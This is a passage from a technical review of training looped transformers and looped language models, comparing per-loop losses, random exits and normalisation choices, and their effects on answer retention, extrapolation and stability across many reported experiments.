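where each term averages over the products it lists. This is a per-step loss with step-specific targets, spread over different lists, like the one that link-following models face when the number of steps matches the chain. It requires a speed of at least 1. With n/2 steps, step t has to get the first 2t products right, so the required speed is 2.

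The formula also explains how well networks tolerate extra steps. With n steps and lists of up to 32 items, training grades the first product at every step from 1 to 32, so the network has to keep it. The logarithmic schedule stops by step 9 on lists of that length, and networks trained on it lost correct answers in long runs.

The formula doesn't explain why networks don't use faster solutions, since finishing early carries no penalty. Doing less work per step may be easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues note that they haven't shown faster solutions were equally easy to train.

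A moving frontier can appear even when the loss is applied only to the last value. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two kinds of network to start from one entity, apply a list of relations and name the final entity. The first kind used a number of steps drawn independently of the list's length, and the correct intermediate entities appeared along the list, advancing one or two positions per step. The second kind used a number of steps matched to the length. In these networks, the current entity stayed at the answer position, and each step fetched the next relation. The two kinds also differ in recall, normalisation and masking, so the schedule may not explain the difference in behaviour.

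### Testing the frontier by changing the hidden state

A readout can make a computation look more orderly than it is, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position partway through a run and let the remaining steps continue. The damage spread only to later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. Causal attention would prevent damage to earlier positions in any case, so the boundary between safe and damaged later positions is more informative. That boundary moved at each network's measured speed, which is good evidence that the frontier is part of how the network computes its answer.

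The same test showed that networks store finished products in different ways. An A5 network repaired a corrupted product almost completely, with average damage of 0.02 on a scale where 1 is total damage. Three other networks, two on S4 and one on S5, barely repaired theirs, with damage of 0.95 to 0.99.

Changing the speed of an existing algorithm is easier than finding the algorithm. From random weights, only 8 of 22 networks learned A5 with n steps. When Zhang and colleagues retrained successful networks on the logarithmic schedule, all four attempts worked, and the speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0. S5 was harder to learn from scratch, but all ten networks learned it after first training on pairs of shuffles.

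Zhang and colleagues had less success forcing the network to work in order by revealing one more item at each step. This worked on the odd-or-even task but failed on A5 and S5, and adding a per-step loss on the items revealed so far didn't help on either group. The failure is weak evidence about per-step losses in general, since most A5 networks failed even when they could see the whole list from the start.

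### Reaching the same end state from different starts

An older explanation for the benefits of random depth concerns where a network ends up when it runs for a long time. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it reaches the same end state from any starting state. The end state may also be a repeating cycle. Two updates to a single number show the difference:

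h(t+1) = h(t) + 1

h(t+1) = (h(t) + 1)/2

The first result depends on the starting value and the number of steps, while the second approaches 1 whatever the starting value. A useful path-independent network also needs recall.

To measure this property, Anil and colleagues run a network on two problems, restart each problem from the other's end state, and check how closely each problem's new end state matches its original one. A perfect match scores 1. On 64-bit prefix sums, one network scored 0.99 and had perfect accuracy, even from starting states chosen to make it fail. Another scored 0.62 and had 67% accuracy, which fell to zero when its starting states were chosen this way.

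They then retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in two ways, either drawing the number of steps at random or starting half of the examples from random noise. Both methods made the networks more path independent and more accurate, on strings of the training length and on longer ones. A penalty on path independence had the opposite effects. The random starting states give better evidence that path independence itself helps, because drawing the number of steps at random also changes which steps the loss applies to.

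But extrapolation doesn't require path independence. The S5 network that Zhang and colleagues tested kept corrupted products, so its end state depended on its path. Networks trained in the same way still got at least 92% of lists completely right at twice the training length. In sets of 16 networks on three tasks, the path-independence score was a poor guide to accuracy on longer lists, with correlations of 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21. A much better guide was how much of a 32-item list a network finished within its training deadline, with correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58.

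Some tasks also need a state that never settles. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point about cellular automata, grids of cells that must change at every step. The same is true of networks that follow another link each time they run another step.

### Where a random number of steps makes training collapse

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that the effect of random depth depends on where the block normalises its hidden state, that is, rescales its numbers to a standard size. They trained a single repeated transformer layer to add two four-digit decimal numbers. Two basic designs are

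h(t+1) = h(t) + f(Norm(h(t)))  (pre-norm)

h(t+1) = Norm(h(t) + f(h(t)))  (post-norm)

Pre-norm networks leave the running total outside the normalisation, so it can grow without limit, while post-norm networks rescale the total at every step. When trained with exactly four steps, both kinds eventually lost accuracy as they ran for longer. The pre-norm networks stayed accurate for longer, but their hidden state kept growing. The hidden state of the post-norm networks stayed bounded but settled into states that gave wrong answers.

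Yang and colleagues then drew the number of steps from six different distributions, mainly using versions of the two designs with extra normalisation, called pre-sandwich and post-sandwich. All six distributions helped the pre-sandwich networks stay accurate far beyond the range of steps used in training, although the networks' states still drifted. The post-sandwich networks trained unreliably. With wide ranges they were prone to collapse, and some never learned to add.

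Such failures can also occur when the depth is fixed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a post-norm language model reached a loss between 2.66 and 2.82 with one to three loops, but stalled at about 7.4 with four. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses a small example to show a possible reason. Rescaling after every step keeps the state bounded, but training from random weights is likely to start where the gradient doesn't lead towards a solution. A wide range of random depths includes some long runs, which probably makes this design even harder to train.

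Yang and colleagues got the post-sandwich design to work by penalizing how much each step amplifies small changes in the state. They drew the number of steps from a distribution that allowed up to 100, and the network stayed 100% accurate however many steps it ran. A random number of steps can therefore work with this design if something else keeps the steps stable.

### Steadier runs, but not always better ones

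The clearest test of what random depth adds is on binary addition, where Kuo and colleagues replaced a fixed schedule of 20 steps with a random number from 15 to 25. Mean best-step accuracy stayed at 34.2%, and the average network still passed 90% only up to 25 digits, but the standard deviation across runs fell from 7.4 points to 4.7.

Replacing matched depth with a window raised the average on addition and Dyck-1, so random exits sometimes help a network solve longer problems. On the other two tasks, both the average and the score one standard deviation above it fell. A researcher who can train many networks and test them on long problems might do better to pick the best run from a schedule without randomness. Someone who can train only one network, or who doesn't know how many steps a new problem needs, has more to gain from random exits, which can also train a network to keep an answer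 it has already found.

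## Simulated state machines: keeping an answer after it is found

Networks that give the right answer on time can still lose it if they keep running. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to simulate simple state machines under three objectives. Every network was perfect at step 32, but by step 64 average accuracy was 22% under one objective and almost 100% under another. The objective with the worst retention had the highest average accuracy on inputs twice as long as those in training, provided the network stopped on time.

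### A Mealy machine and the network that runs it

A Mealy machine is a finite automaton that also produces an output each time it reads a symbol. A table sets out its moves, as in this small example:

| Current state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | moves to B, outputs 1 | stays in A, outputs 0 |
| B | moves to C, outputs 0 | moves to A, outputs 1 |
| C | moves to A, outputs 0 | moves to B, outputs 0 |

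If the machine starts in A and reads 0, 0, 1, it moves to B, then C, then back to B, and outputs 1, 0, 0. If the first symbol is 1 instead, it stays in A, then moves to B and back to A, and outputs 0, 1, 1, so changing one early symbol can change every later state and output.

Zhou and colleagues generated random machines with 4, 6 or 8 states. The network reads the machine's table, its starting state and up to 32 input symbols. State names change from example to example, so the network must look up each move in the table. At each symbol's position, it predicts the machine's state and output after that symbol.

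The shared block has two transformer layers and receives the problem again at every step:

h(t+1) = F(h(t) + e(x))

Here e(x) is the encoded input. Each position can read only the table and the symbols up to its own. The network has no labels for positions or steps. In the main experiments, training runs one step per symbol, so a 12-symbol input has its exit at step 12.

### Which positions to grade at the exit

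Let a(k, t) be the network's answer at position k after step t, and y(k) the correct state and output there. For an input of n symbols, the three losses are:

- Last position: ℓ(a(n, n), y(n))
- Every position: (1/n)·[ℓ(a(1, n), y(1)) + … + ℓ(a(n, n), y(n))]
- One random position: ℓ(a(K, n), y(K)), with K equally likely to be any position from 1 to n

All three are final-step losses, and they differ only in which positions they grade. For the input 0, 0, 1, grading every position means checking after step 3 that the three positions give B, C and B, with no grading after step 1 or step 2. Grading one random position gives the same loss on average as grading them all.

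Training on inputs of different lengths links positions to steps, as it did for group products, because later symbols can't affect earlier positions. Last-position training grades position 5 only after step 5, position 6 only after step 6, and so on. Every-position training also grades position 5 at each later step up to 32, so the network has to keep that answer for up to 27 steps.

### How many answers survive extra steps

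The table gives averages over three networks per objective, each tested on 512 inputs of 32 symbols. An answer is correct in the first four numeric columns if the last position has the right state and output, while in the final column all 32 positions must be right at the same time.

| Graded at the exit | Step 32 | Step 40 | Step 64 | Step 96 | All positions, step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 100% | 28.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
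| Every position | 100% | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| One random position | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

Under last-position training, accuracy had already dropped to 60.8% one step after the exit. No training input was longer than 32 symbols, so all three objectives graded position 32 only at step 32. The other two objectives therefore can't have improved retention by grading this answer at later steps. Their networks must have learned to hold answers at earlier positions and applied the same rule at position 32, which is plausible because the block has no position labels.

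The gap between 94.3% and 99.8% is weak evidence that grading one random position works better than grading every position, because it comes from a single network. Two of the three every-position networks kept 100% of their answers at step 64, and the third kept 82.8%. The result does show that grading one position per example was enough for retention, as long as it wasn't always the last position.

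### Varying the exit

Both objectives with good retention need the correct state at intermediate positions, while random exits need only the final answer. Zhou and colleagues compared two schedules that apply the loss only at the last position of an n-symbol input. One always stops at step n + 4. The other, random exits, stops at a step chosen uniformly from n to n + 8. Both average n + 4 steps, and the total number of times the block ran during training differed by less than 0.1%.

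| 32-symbol inputs, six networks per schedule | Step 36 | Step 48 | Step 64 | Step 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit always at n + 4 | 94.0% | 38.2% | 30.0% | 26.8% |
| Exit random, n to n + 8 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 79.8% |

The random-exit network scored higher at step 64 in all six pairs. The random-exit networks lost less than two points between steps 36 and 64, so most of their errors at step 64 were on problems they had never learned to solve. Two of the six scored about 60% at step 64, and three scored 100%. Random exits helped the networks keep answers they had found, but may have made the task harder to learn.

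On average, this schedule is equivalent to a repeated-answer loss spread evenly over steps n to n + 8. A network that processes one symbol per step has the answer by step n, so unlike the early grading in Chen's graph experiment, this loss doesn't reward guessing.

Spare steps help less if the exit is fixed. Networks that always stopped at n + 8 during training had perfect accuracy at step 40 but only 57.9% at step 64. A network can also use spare steps to work more slowly. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks with twice as many steps as symbols, position k first became correct at step 2k − 1, about half the usual pace. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on group products. On binary addition, Kuo and colleagues likewise found that random exits made answers steadier across step counts but did not guarantee better extrapolation.

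Repeated grading is also associated with keeping correct answers on Sudoku. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a Tiny Recursive Model for 512 segments. It solved 875 of 1,000 hard puzzles at some point, and it never lost the solution to 859 of those 875. They didn't train a version with a different loss, so something other than repeated grading may explain why the model kept its answers.

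### Truncated gradients can prevent learning

Progressive training, which Bansal and colleagues introduced to stop networks losing their answers, combines a random exit with truncated gradients. Zhou and colleagues separated these two ingredients. Both of their versions use the loss

L = ½·ℓ(a(n, n + 8), y(n)) + ½·ℓ(a(n, T), y(n))

where T is a random exit from n to n + 8. The first term has full gradients in both versions. In the progressive version, the gradient of the second term stops at a random earlier step. In the control, it goes back through the whole run. The examples, exits and loss weights are the same.

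All three control networks learned to process 32 symbols perfectly and still scored 97.9% on average at step 64. Two of the three progressive networks never scored above 60%, so they mostly failed to learn the task and had few correct answers to lose. The third reached 100% at step 40 but fell to 77.0% by step 64 and 26.6% by step 96.

Truncation was clearly the obstacle in this recipe. Half of the progressive loss still had full gradients, and networks trained only on the exit at n + 8, with full gradients, all reached 100% at that exit. Adding a truncated second term therefore probably interfered with learning, rather than just failing to provide useful information. One possible reason is that the truncated term trains the late steps to improve the answer from whatever state they receive, without teaching the early steps to supply a better state.

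This doesn't mean progressive training is a poor method in general. Bansal and colleagues' maze network did learn to keep its answers. They used convolutional networks and allowed early exits, whereas Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to a transformer and excluded exits before step n.

### Swapping one state for another

When Zhou and colleagues read position 1 of the last-position networks after step 1, position 2 after step 2 and so on, every state and output was correct. But at step 32, the networks never had all 32 positions right, because they had lost some of the intermediate answers. These errors therefore don't show that the networks had learned a shortcut to the final answer.

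Zhou and colleagues also changed the hidden state to test whether the networks use those intermediate answers. In the small machine above, the input 1, 0, 1 leads through states A, B and A, and 0, 0, 1 leads through B, C and B. Suppose you copy the hidden state at position 1 from the second run into the first, just after step 1. If the network runs the machine from the copied state, the first run should continue to C and B.

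The experiment used pairs of 32-symbol inputs for the same machine that differed only in their first eight symbols. Zhou and colleagues copied the 128 numbers at position 8 after step 8 from one run to the other, then let the network continue. They scored the 237 pairs for which the copied state should change at least one later state or output. For all 237 pairs, each of ten last-position networks produced the correct state and output for the copied state at every position from 9 to 32. Each position again had to be read at its own step, because the new answers faded as quickly as the old ones.

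Correctly producing 24 successive states and outputs after such a change is unusually strong evidence that a network has learned the intended algorithm. The copied numbers may contain more than the machine's state, so the test doesn't show how the network represents that state.

The result also shows that a loss on the last position can teach exact step-by-step execution. However, the range of training lengths probably helped a lot, because it gave each position a target at its own step. Training only on 32-symbol inputs would test whether networks can learn the machine without that help.

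### A readable answer may not be a finished state

A network that has the right answer at one position and will keep it might be able to stop updating that position safely. Some methods stop updating positions to save computation, although they usually wait for a signal other than the right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested stopping at the earliest possible moment by freezing position k's hidden state at step k, as soon as its answer could be read. The other positions continued to update and could still read the frozen ones.

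Freezing the states nearly always made the final answer wrong. Accuracy at the last position fell from 100% to 4.1% in the networks trained on one random position, and to 6.3% in the random-exit control networks from the gradient experiment. Last-position networks with about 32 times as many parameters in the block failed too. Saving each answer outside the network, without freezing its state, kept almost all the answers correct. The answers were therefore correct when Zhou and colleagues froze the states, but those states still had to change for the network to answer correctly at later positions.

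Waiting a few more steps before freezing each position fixed the problem. The networks trained on one random position scored 99.8% with a two-step delay. The random-exit networks scored 87.2% with a two-step delay and 99.8% with a four-step delay.

Positions 1 and 2 stayed correct, but accuracy at position 3 fell to 68% in the last-position networks. The only difference in the states available to position 3 at step 3 was that position 1 had missed one update. Zhou and colleagues suggest that states may carry information about timing or order. To compute position 3, the network has to find the state at position 2 without any position labels, and it could do so by selecting the most recently computed state. Freezing position 1 immediately might make the states at positions 1 and 2 look equally recent.

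Liang and colleagues found something like this marker in another kind of looped transformer without position labels. A few steps after the network worked out an intermediate entity, its state still held the entity but had lost a property that the next update needed. The researchers could read the entity from this older state correctly 96.9% of the time, but using the state as input for the next relation gave the correct next entity a score of only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh state. Adding one fixed vector to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.

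Zhou and colleagues saw a similar loss in networks trained on every position. They copied a state into position 16 four steps late and tried to make position 17 follow it. At first, position 17 kept its old answer every time, much as finished products stayed unchanged in the networks Zhang and colleagues studied. When they also reset position 17 to its own earlier state, it followed a fresh copied state in 94.6% of cases but a four-step-old one in only 26.3%, although the correct answer could still be read from the older state every time. Resetting position 17 without copying anything gave almost the same figure, 26.2%.

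A timing marker can't easily explain every case. Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing in the maze network from Bansal and colleagues. That network's convolutional layers can tell neighbouring positions apart. Without freezing, it solved all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes and kept them solved through step 120. When each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer had stopped changing, the network solved none. With a wait of two more steps it solved 28, and with a wait of four it solved all 32. The test used only one trained network, but it suggests that the need for a delay isn't limited to transformers without position labels.

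Stopping early may reduce accuracy less in language models. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) notes that when a word's computation stops early, copying its last attention data into the skipped steps generally preserves accuracy. These models don't necessarily stop at the first step with a correct answer, so the two findings needn't conflict.

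### Better retention does not guarantee longer reach

Zhou and colleagues then tested the networks on 64-symbol inputs, twice the longest training length. The random-exit row shows the control from the gradient experiment.

| Training objective | Step 64 | Step 72 | Step 128 | Each network at step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 97.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% | 100%, 93.4%, 100% |
| Every position | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 100%, 100%, 30.1% |
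| One random position | 85.9% | 85.4% | 74.7% | 100%, 82.0%, 75.6% |
| Last position, random exit | 86.1% | 96.3% | 77.1% | 61.1%, 99.6%, 97.5% |

The best training method here depends on the step at which the methods are compared. At step 64, last-position training had the highest average, although it was by far the worst at keeping answers on 32-symbol inputs. Eight steps later, it was the worst here too. Random-exit training improved by 10 points over the same eight steps, mainly because one network needed extra time.

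Each average covers only three networks, and one failed network pulled the every-position average below that of last-position training. The other two networks graded at every position were perfect. A larger comparison, with six pairs of networks, also found no consistent advantage for grading every position. Zhou and colleagues measured the longest tested input on which each network was at least 99% accurate when it took one step per symbol. Grading every position increased this length in three pairs and reduced it in three. In one pair it fell from 88 symbols to 72, and in another it rose from 56 to 80.

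Which of these objectives is better therefore depends on how the network will be used. If the input's length is known and the network can stop at the right step, last-position training may be enough. If the stopping time is uncertain, random exits make the answer much more likely to still be correct if it is read late, and they need no intermediate labels. They are less suitable if every intermediate state must still be readable at the end. On 32-symbol inputs at step 64, the random-exit control had all positions right in 29.6% of cases, compared with 96.0% for training on one random position.

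These recommendations are based on one family of artificial machines and mostly on one small architecture. The 512 test inputs for each network came from only 16 machines, so they provide less independent evidence than 512 unrelated inputs would.

Wang and colleagues found a sharper conflict between retention and extrapolation on a different task, in which items in five boxes swap places. They trained a converted language model on at most 32 swaps. The target for each step was the correct arrangement after that swap, and training never ran past the last swap. On 512 swaps, the model tracked all five items correctly in 95.5% of cases when it stopped at the last swap, but it lost the answer within a few extra steps. So grading every step doesn't teach a model to keep its answer if no graded step comes after the answer is complete.

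When Wang and colleagues added training steps in which the model had to hold its final answer, the model still did well on inputs of the training length, but its accuracy on 512 swaps fell below 1%. They argue that the block can't easily learn both to keep changing the state and to leave it unchanged. The conflict was less severe in another version trained to hold its answer, which used a random number of steps and varied position numbering. It averaged 76.9% on 512 swaps, with large differences between runs. On the name-passing task, the version trained to hold its answer generalized to longer inputs than the version without that training.

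They instead trained the model to recognise when it had finished, without making it hold the answer. The existing readout also learned to predict "yes" or "no" for whether all the swaps were complete. In testing, once at least six of eight consecutive steps gave a "yes", the model returned the answer from the first of those steps. On 512 swaps this gave 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when the experimenters told the same models exactly when to stop.

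## Language models: grading every loop or a random one

A looped language model predicts the next word of a text in repeated steps, called loops. Nobody can say how many loops that should take or what the network should hold along the way, so designers usually give every graded loop the same target, the word that actually comes next. Huginn's training grades one loop chosen at random, while training for Ouro, a later family of models, grades every loop. In small models, grading every loop can make the later loops almost useless, but most of the harm disappears when training also controls the size of the hidden state.

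### Where Huginn and Ouro put the weight

Geiping and colleagues draw Huginn's number of loops, T, in two stages:

τ ~ Normal(mean log 32 − 1/8, standard deviation 1/2)

T = 1 + Poisson(e^τ)

In Huginn's training, the median run has about 29 loops, about one run in 20 has more than 64, and about one in 1,000 stops within the first four. On average, random stopping is equivalent to a per-step loss that weights each loop by how often runs stop there, so the first four loops together get about 0.1% of the weight.

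Each run starts from random noise, and the block doesn't receive the loop number. When Geiping and colleagues made the block depend on the loop number, the models couldn't extrapolate, which lends some support to the suspicion about step embeddings in Chen's graph network. In small tests, sending gradients through exactly eight loops worked as well as sending them through a random number of loops.

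Ouro's recipe comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). As in PonderNet, the model learns when to stop, here through a small layer called a gate, and p(t), the chance of stopping exactly at loop t, weights the loss:

L = p(1)·ℓ(a(1), y) + … + p(4)·ℓ(a(4), y) − β·H(p)

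H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which is highest when all four loops are equally likely. Without this term, training tends to eventually put almost all the weight on loop 4, which turns the loss into a final-step loss. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate can lower the loss by moving probability towards them. Those loops then get more training and improve further, which is the kind of feedback that Kuo and colleagues suspected on binary addition.

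The effect of β is easy to calculate. If the gate could predict the loss at every loop, its best choice would be

p(t) ∝ exp(−ℓ(t)/β)

If the four losses were 2.60, 2.40, 2.33 and 2.30, the weights with β = 0.1 would be about 2%, 17%, 34% and 46%. With β = 0.05, they would be about 0.1%, 8%, 33% and 59%, and with β = 0 the last loop would get all the weight. Zhu and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.05 to give the model more freedom. They also cut the number of loops from eight to four after the loss became unstable. They attribute the instability to gradients compounding over many loops.

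Ouro's training therefore puts far more weight on early loops than Huginn's does, but each of Ouro's loops is also much deeper. Huginn's block has four layers, while Ouro's has 24 or 48. An answer after Ouro's first loop comes from a network as deep as many ordinary language models, so grading it is less premature than grading an answer after Huginn's first loop.

The smaller Ouro model improves with each loop up to four. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scores 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. With eight loops, which is beyond the trained range, its score falls to 64.5%. The drop is much steeper for the larger model after fine-tuning to write out long solutions. Its score on olympiad problems falls from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight, perhaps because small errors in each word accumulate.

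### Comparing the two recipes on the same model

Huginn and Ouro differ in size, data and architecture, so we can't tell from their scores which loss is better. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) make a closer comparison in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*. They trained some models on a loss at each of eight loops, weighted by the model's own stopping probabilities, with a penalty that favours early stops. They trained others without a stopping gate, using a final-step loss after a random number of loops, about eight on average.

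With a weak penalty, the per-loop models were about 0.3 bits per byte of text worse than the random-depth models after one loop. With a penalty ten times stronger, they were about 0.06 bits per byte better. Grading every loop therefore helped the early loops only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the learned weights from drifting towards the late loops.

When the stronger version stopped after about three loops on average, it beat random-depth models run for three loops by about 0.02 bits per byte. But if the random-depth models' training depths followed a Poisson distribution with mean 8, only about 4% of those depths were three loops or fewer. When the researchers retrained the smallest random-depth model with shallower depths, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size. Most of the remaining lead came from giving different words different numbers of loops.

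This is roughly what the equivalence between random exits and weighted per-step losses predicts. How much weight a loop gets seems to matter more than whether training grades the loops together or one at a time. The comparison is imperfect because gradients passed through all eight loops in the per-loop models but only four in the others.

### A per-loop loss that made later loops useless

Sharma and Vu found a case where grading every loop was clearly harmful. They trained four-loop models with 44 and 129 million parameters to predict Wikipedia text. They varied which loops the loss applied to and whether the readout normalised the hidden state first, as most modern language models do.

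The table gives the perplexity after four loops and the average size of the final hidden state. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely words.

| Loss | Readout | 44M: perplexity | 44M: state size | 129M: perplexity | 129M: state size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | Normalised | 5.40 | 5,674 | 4.88 | 5,997 |
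| Every loop | Normalised | 6.04 | 39,207 | 5.35 | 56,051 |
| Last loop | Raw | 5.30 | 15 | 4.92 | 24 |
| Every loop | Raw | 5.38 | 44 | 4.92 | 77 |
| Last loop | Normalised, with a penalty on size | 5.28 | 21 | 4.81 | 27 |
| Every loop | Normalised, with a penalty on size | 5.44 | 17 | 4.91 | 22 |

With a normalised readout, grading every loop raised perplexity by 10 to 12% and made the extra loops nearly useless. On a separate test sample, the 44M model's perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With a raw readout, perplexity fell from 5.14 after one loop to 4.94 after four.

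Sharma and Vu explain this by splitting the hidden state into a size s and a direction u, so that h = s·u:

1. The normalised readout discards s. Multiplying the state by ten changes neither the answer nor the loss at that loop, so this loss gives no signal about how large the state should be.
2. The block also normalises its input, but it adds its output b(u) to the original state. The new state is s·u + b(u).
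3. The part of b(u) that points along u makes the state larger. The rest turns it, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/s.
4. If the block keeps adding to the size, the loss at the current loop can't oppose the growth. Losses at later loops can oppose it indirectly, but their signal also weakens as s grows.
5. Once the state is very large, an update of ordinary size barely turns it. The readout depends only on direction, so the answer hardly changes.

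For example, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 5 by about 11 degrees and a state of length 500 by about a tenth of a degree.

But a large state can't be the whole explanation. The models trained on only the last loop also had states thousands of units long, yet they depended on their later loops. In the 129M version, cross-entropy fell from 5.52 after one loop to 1.54 after four. These models' updates must have been large enough to change the state's direction despite its length.

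The per-loop loss probably supplies the missing incentive for a large state. All four loops have the same target, so once the first loop makes a good prediction, the loss penalises a later loop that disturbs it. A large state makes the prediction harder to disturb, and with a normalised readout the loss doesn't penalise its size. This would explain why the harm occurs only when there is a loss at every loop and the readout ignores size.

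One of Sharma and Vu's tests fits this account. They reset the state after every loop to the size it had after the first, and the loss barely changed. But in the models with normalised readouts, the reset only reduced the state to about half its size on average, so the state had already grown very large in the first loop. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the state were small.

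Wasted loops can't explain all the harm either, because the normalised per-loop models were already 6 to 9% worse than the raw ones after a single loop.

Once the readout or a penalty exposed the state's size, grading every loop raised perplexity by 0 to 3%. Even this increase is uncertain, because on the separate test sample the raw 129M model trained on every loop did slightly better after four loops than the one trained on the last loop (4.55 compared with 4.71).

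Weighting the losses by learned exit probabilities, as Ouro does, didn't stop the growth in Sharma and Vu's models. Ouro avoids the problem by normalising the state between loops, but this doesn't guarantee that extra loops will improve the predictions. Sharma and Vu trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models with Ouro's architecture on about 1.3 billion tokens, and the models' predictions were almost the same after one loop as after four. The published Ouro was trained on thousands of times as much data, and its text predictions improve up to about the third loop.

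A modest early loss may even help the final answer slightly. Le and colleagues tested a two-loop version of Google's Gemma, always giving the last loop's loss a weight of 1. Raising the first loop's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the first exit's average accuracy by almost four points, to 46.0%, and the last exit's from 52.4% to 52.6%. A weight of 0.30 raised the first exit to 48.5% but lowered the last to 52.2%. The changes at the last exit are small enough to be noise, and they show no sign of serious harm.

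They also report a much larger benefit from spreading the training signal over loops. Reinforcement learning on Ouro's larger reasoning model raised its score on a set of mathematics problems to 86.0% when the reward applied to predictions at every loop, compared with 71.6% when it applied only to the last. The test limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from shorter solutions.

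### The usable range follows the trained range

Kolokolov's experiments on loop counts show a milder version of the same effect. In these models, each of six layers runs several times before the next one starts. From the second pass on, a learned number between 0 and 1 scales the layer's updates, so a repeat can do anything from almost nothing (near 0) to as much as a full layer (near 1).

These numbers averaged about 0.67 when training always used two passes, 0.63 when it drew the number of passes at random from two to four, and only 0.33 when it drew from one to six. Kolokolov's explanation is that a model that must sometimes answer after one pass has to do most of the computation in that pass, which leaves only small corrections for the later ones.

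The table gives the cross-entropy on new text. An ordinary six-layer model scored 2.951, and a 12-layer one scored 2.818.

| Passes in training | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | not tested |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| Random, 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

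Each model works well over the range of passes used in its training. Training with a random number of passes also lets the models tolerate somewhat more passes, but neither improved beyond its trained range.

Requiring an answer after one pass also made little difference to quality here. The best result with one to six passes, 2.916, is about as good as the fixed schedule's 2.919. The models had normalised readouts, so small later corrections don't by themselves cause the loss of quality that Sharma and Vu saw. Kolokolov attributes the difference between the two random schedules to the lower bound, but the upper bound changed too. Testing a schedule of two to six passes would separate the effects of the two bounds.

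### Is ignoring the later loops a shortcut?

A model that does all its work in one loop hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut, because predicting text has no single intended algorithm, and using four loops when one is enough would waste computation. Relying on one loop would be a shortcut if the model predicted ordinary text well but failed on problems that need several loops.

Perplexity is a poor test of whether a model can chain operations together. It averages over all the words in a text, and many of them, such as the second half of a common phrase, take little computation to predict. A model could therefore lose most of this ability with only a small change in its perplexity. Sharma and Vu measured only prediction quality in their small models, so we can't tell from their results whether the models that ignored later loops had lost it.

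Arithmetic with a known number of operations is more revealing. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on Mano, a task of finding the remainder when an expression such as (a × b) + c is divided by 23. On expressions with ten operations, a two-layer network that ran once scored 21.5%, while one that looped its two layers six times scored 98.1%. In another experiment, looping didn't increase the number of facts a network could store. A language model that didn't use its later loops would therefore be more likely to fail at combining facts than at recalling them.

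### Separating the loss from the choice of exit

Mano also allows a cleaner test of how per-loop losses affect the computation. In a model like Ouro, a learned gate controls both when the model stops and how much training each loop gets. If early stopping works badly, the gate may be selecting the wrong loop, or training may have left no good loop to select. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) separated these explanations.

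They trained networks that ran a four-layer block up to six times. Some networks used a learned gate to weight each loop's loss. Others used fixed weights, either equal or tilted towards the early loops, with 30% of the weight on the first loop, 21% on the second and 17% on the last. The fixed-weight networks had no gate to decide when to stop, so the researchers used a simple rule, such as stopping once the most likely answer was far enough ahead of the second most likely.

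The weights tilted towards early loops worked best. Networks with these weights reached 99% accuracy after 3.5 loops on average with a fixed exit, and after about 1.5 with the simple stopping rule. Networks with equal weights needed all six loops to reach 98% with a fixed exit and never reached 99%. The best networks with learned gates and the tilted distribution as their target passed 95% but never reached 98%.

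Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights but couldn't improve one trained with a learned gate, so the problem lay mainly in the hidden states that gated training had produced. One network trained with a learned gate reached only 76.1% accuracy even after all six loops, which no stopping rule could have fixed.

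Heavy early grading did no harm here, although giving early steps 6% of the weight was enough to harm Chen's graph networks. The early targets are often within reach, because a four-layer block can apparently solve many of these expressions in one or two loops. When they aren't, the network has little to base a guess on, because the remainder of most expressions depends on every part. The experiment didn't test a loss on only the last loop, so it can't show whether early grading was better than none.

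Popescu and colleagues could change only the stopping rule in the two released Ouro models. They compared Ouro's gate with simple rules on six benchmarks per model. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, so neither approach had a clear advantage. Ouro's gate may avoid the problems seen on Mano because Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and retrained the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the loss.

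### LOTUS: targets from written reasoning

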